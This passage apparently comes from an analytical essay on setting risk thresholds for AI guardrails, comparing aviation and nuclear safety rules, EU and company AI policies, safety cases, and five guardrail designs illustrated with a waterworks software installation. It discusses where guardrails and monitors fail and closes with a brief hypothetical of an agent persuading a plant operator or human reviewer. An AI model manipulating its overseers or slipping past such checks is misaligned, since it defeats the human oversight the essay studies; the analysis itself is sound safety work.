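The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) lists design techniques such as backup systems and isolating components from one another, and warns that one technique alone is seldom adequate. It also tells designers to assume that more failures will follow a first one during the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. Designers can therefore use probability to help decide which combinations of failures a design has to survive, but not to justify a design that a single failure would defeat.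 Its replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still describes its methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgment.

Engineers don't assign software a failure probability in these calculations. Under the industry standard DO-178C, developers follow a more demanding process of design, testing and review when a failure would have worse consequences. This avoids relying on a number that can't be checked, but as Littlewood and Strigini argued, a good development process doesn't show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. A guardrail's world model is also software, so an aircraft designer could not simply enter its claimed failure rate into a fault tree.

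Nuclear regulators combine numerical limits with physical safeguards. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a standard that critics call vague. With this middle band, an estimate that is off by a factor of three will often leave the operator's duties unchanged, whereas with a single cutoff it could turn a refusal into an approval. A guardrail could use a similar band, in which an action goes ahead only with extra safeguards or a person's approval.

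The Dutch limits lower the permitted yearly probability of an accident a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. The limit is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. The strictest limits therefore apply to the accidents with the least data.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its numerical goals mainly to help decide whether to impose new requirements on existing plants. The plants must also have safety margins and several barriers between the fuel and the public, including sealed fuel rods, a thick steel vessel and a containment building. These barriers matter most when the risk calculation is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the core partly melted through a sequence of events that the Reactor Safety Study had not properly covered, but the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. However,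 barriers can fail together, as they did at Fukushima.

### What AI rules ask for

AI rules mostly avoid probability limits. The EU's AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues consider this a useful first filter because computing power is easy to measure, but they also consider computing power a very imperfect guide to risk. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to meet those duties, define levels of risk by what a model can do and may add estimates of the risk itself.

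The main company frameworks also rely on capability thresholds, abilities that trigger additional safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the EU code and California's law on advanced AI. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels such as High and Critical, was still the foundation of its approach.

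Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied particular safeguards to particular model abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Even an easily tested threshold therefore offers limited protection if the company can change what happens when a model crosses it.

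Testing whether a model can break into a practice network is much easier than estimating the chance that it will help cause a disaster. But somebody still has to decide which ability is dangerous enough to require safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help. The company then uses a number it cannot check to help set the threshold, rather than to decide each release directly.

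Another option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that safety cases originated in safety-critical industries. A regulator can examine each step and ask for better evidence where the argument is weak. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing an unacceptable risk, so people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A safety case can make that decision easier to defend if the argument rests on a testable claim, such as that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the harm.

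Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. This is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but a company can easily ignore a threshold that only informs its decisions. Under a stricter rule, an estimate above the limit would stop the action, and an estimate below it would never be enough for approval. This rule fits the available evidence, because near misses and failed stress tests can show that a risk is too high, while hardly any test can show that it is below one in a million.

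### Five designs for a guardrail

A guardrail doesn't have to use a fixed probability, and some of the alternatives are easier to test.

| Design | What operators can test | What they can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Block actions above a fixed probability of harm | Estimates of common harms, and calculations on cases with known answers | Whether an estimate of one in a million is right |
| Block actions that add too much risk compared with doing nothing | The added rate of minor harms, by holding back some actions at random | The added risk of a catastrophe |
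| Choose the action with the lowest estimated risk | The order of actions with known accident rates | The order of actions that have never caused an accident |
| Refuse unfamiliar actions | How many deliberately unusual actions the guardrail stops | Whether every dangerous action looks unusual |
| Limit irreversible actions | Whether backups restore the system and physical limits hold | Whether the operators have found every irreversible effect |

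Comparing an action with doing nothing cancels some errors. Suppose the guardrail estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 2 in 10 million with the new software and 1 in 10 million without it. If both figures are ten times too low because the world model underestimates sensor failures, the software still doubles the risk. The error doesn't cancel if the model omits a hazard that only the new software creates.

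Koessler and colleagues want regulators to measure the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues uses log-odds, which would treat the two rises almost identically when both risks are small, so it would need a different limit for each kind of harm. The baseline can also be disputed. If each AI company compares its model with what its competitors are likely to release, they can all justify reckless releases by pointing to one another.

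A guardrail that only ranks actions will always approve one of them, even if all of them are dangerous. Including "do nothing" among the options solves part of this problem, but at the waterworks doing nothing could mean leaving a chlorine dosing fault unfixed.

Refusing unfamiliar actions requires no definition of harm. This is an advantage because, as Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, there are theoretical as well as practical limits to specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules. But someone still has to define "unfamiliar", and installing software that misreads the units may look exactly like a thousand earlier installations that went well. A strict definition would also block useful new actions, including some needed in an emergency.

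Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear. Simply shutting the system down may not be safe. For example, a self-driving car can't safely turn off its controller in traffic. At the waterworks, the backup could be the old software with the pump set to a fixed dose.

Limits on irreversible actions make safety depend less on prediction and more on engineering. The plant could keep the old software ready to restore, try the new version on one pump, and fit a mechanical limiter that stops any pump from delivering a dangerous dose. Suppose testers try 3,000 dangerous installations in a test plant and the guardrail blocks them all, then command an overdose 3,000 times and the limiter prevents it every time. By the rule of three, each safeguard probably fails less than one time in 1,000.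 If the failures are independent, a dangerous installation gets past both less than about once in a million times. Showing this by testing the two safeguards together would take three million trials instead of 6,000.

Independence is plausible if the software can't reach the limiter, but much less plausible if the limit is a setting in the same software. Dickson points out that a proof about a machine is useful only if the actual machine matches the one in the proof. The same is true of these tests, so someone has to inspect the limiter at each plant.

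The limiter also works only because there is a physical quantity to limit. An agent that sends a plant operator a persuasive message can't take it back once the operator has acted on it. The plant could have another person read messages first, but that person might be persuaded too.
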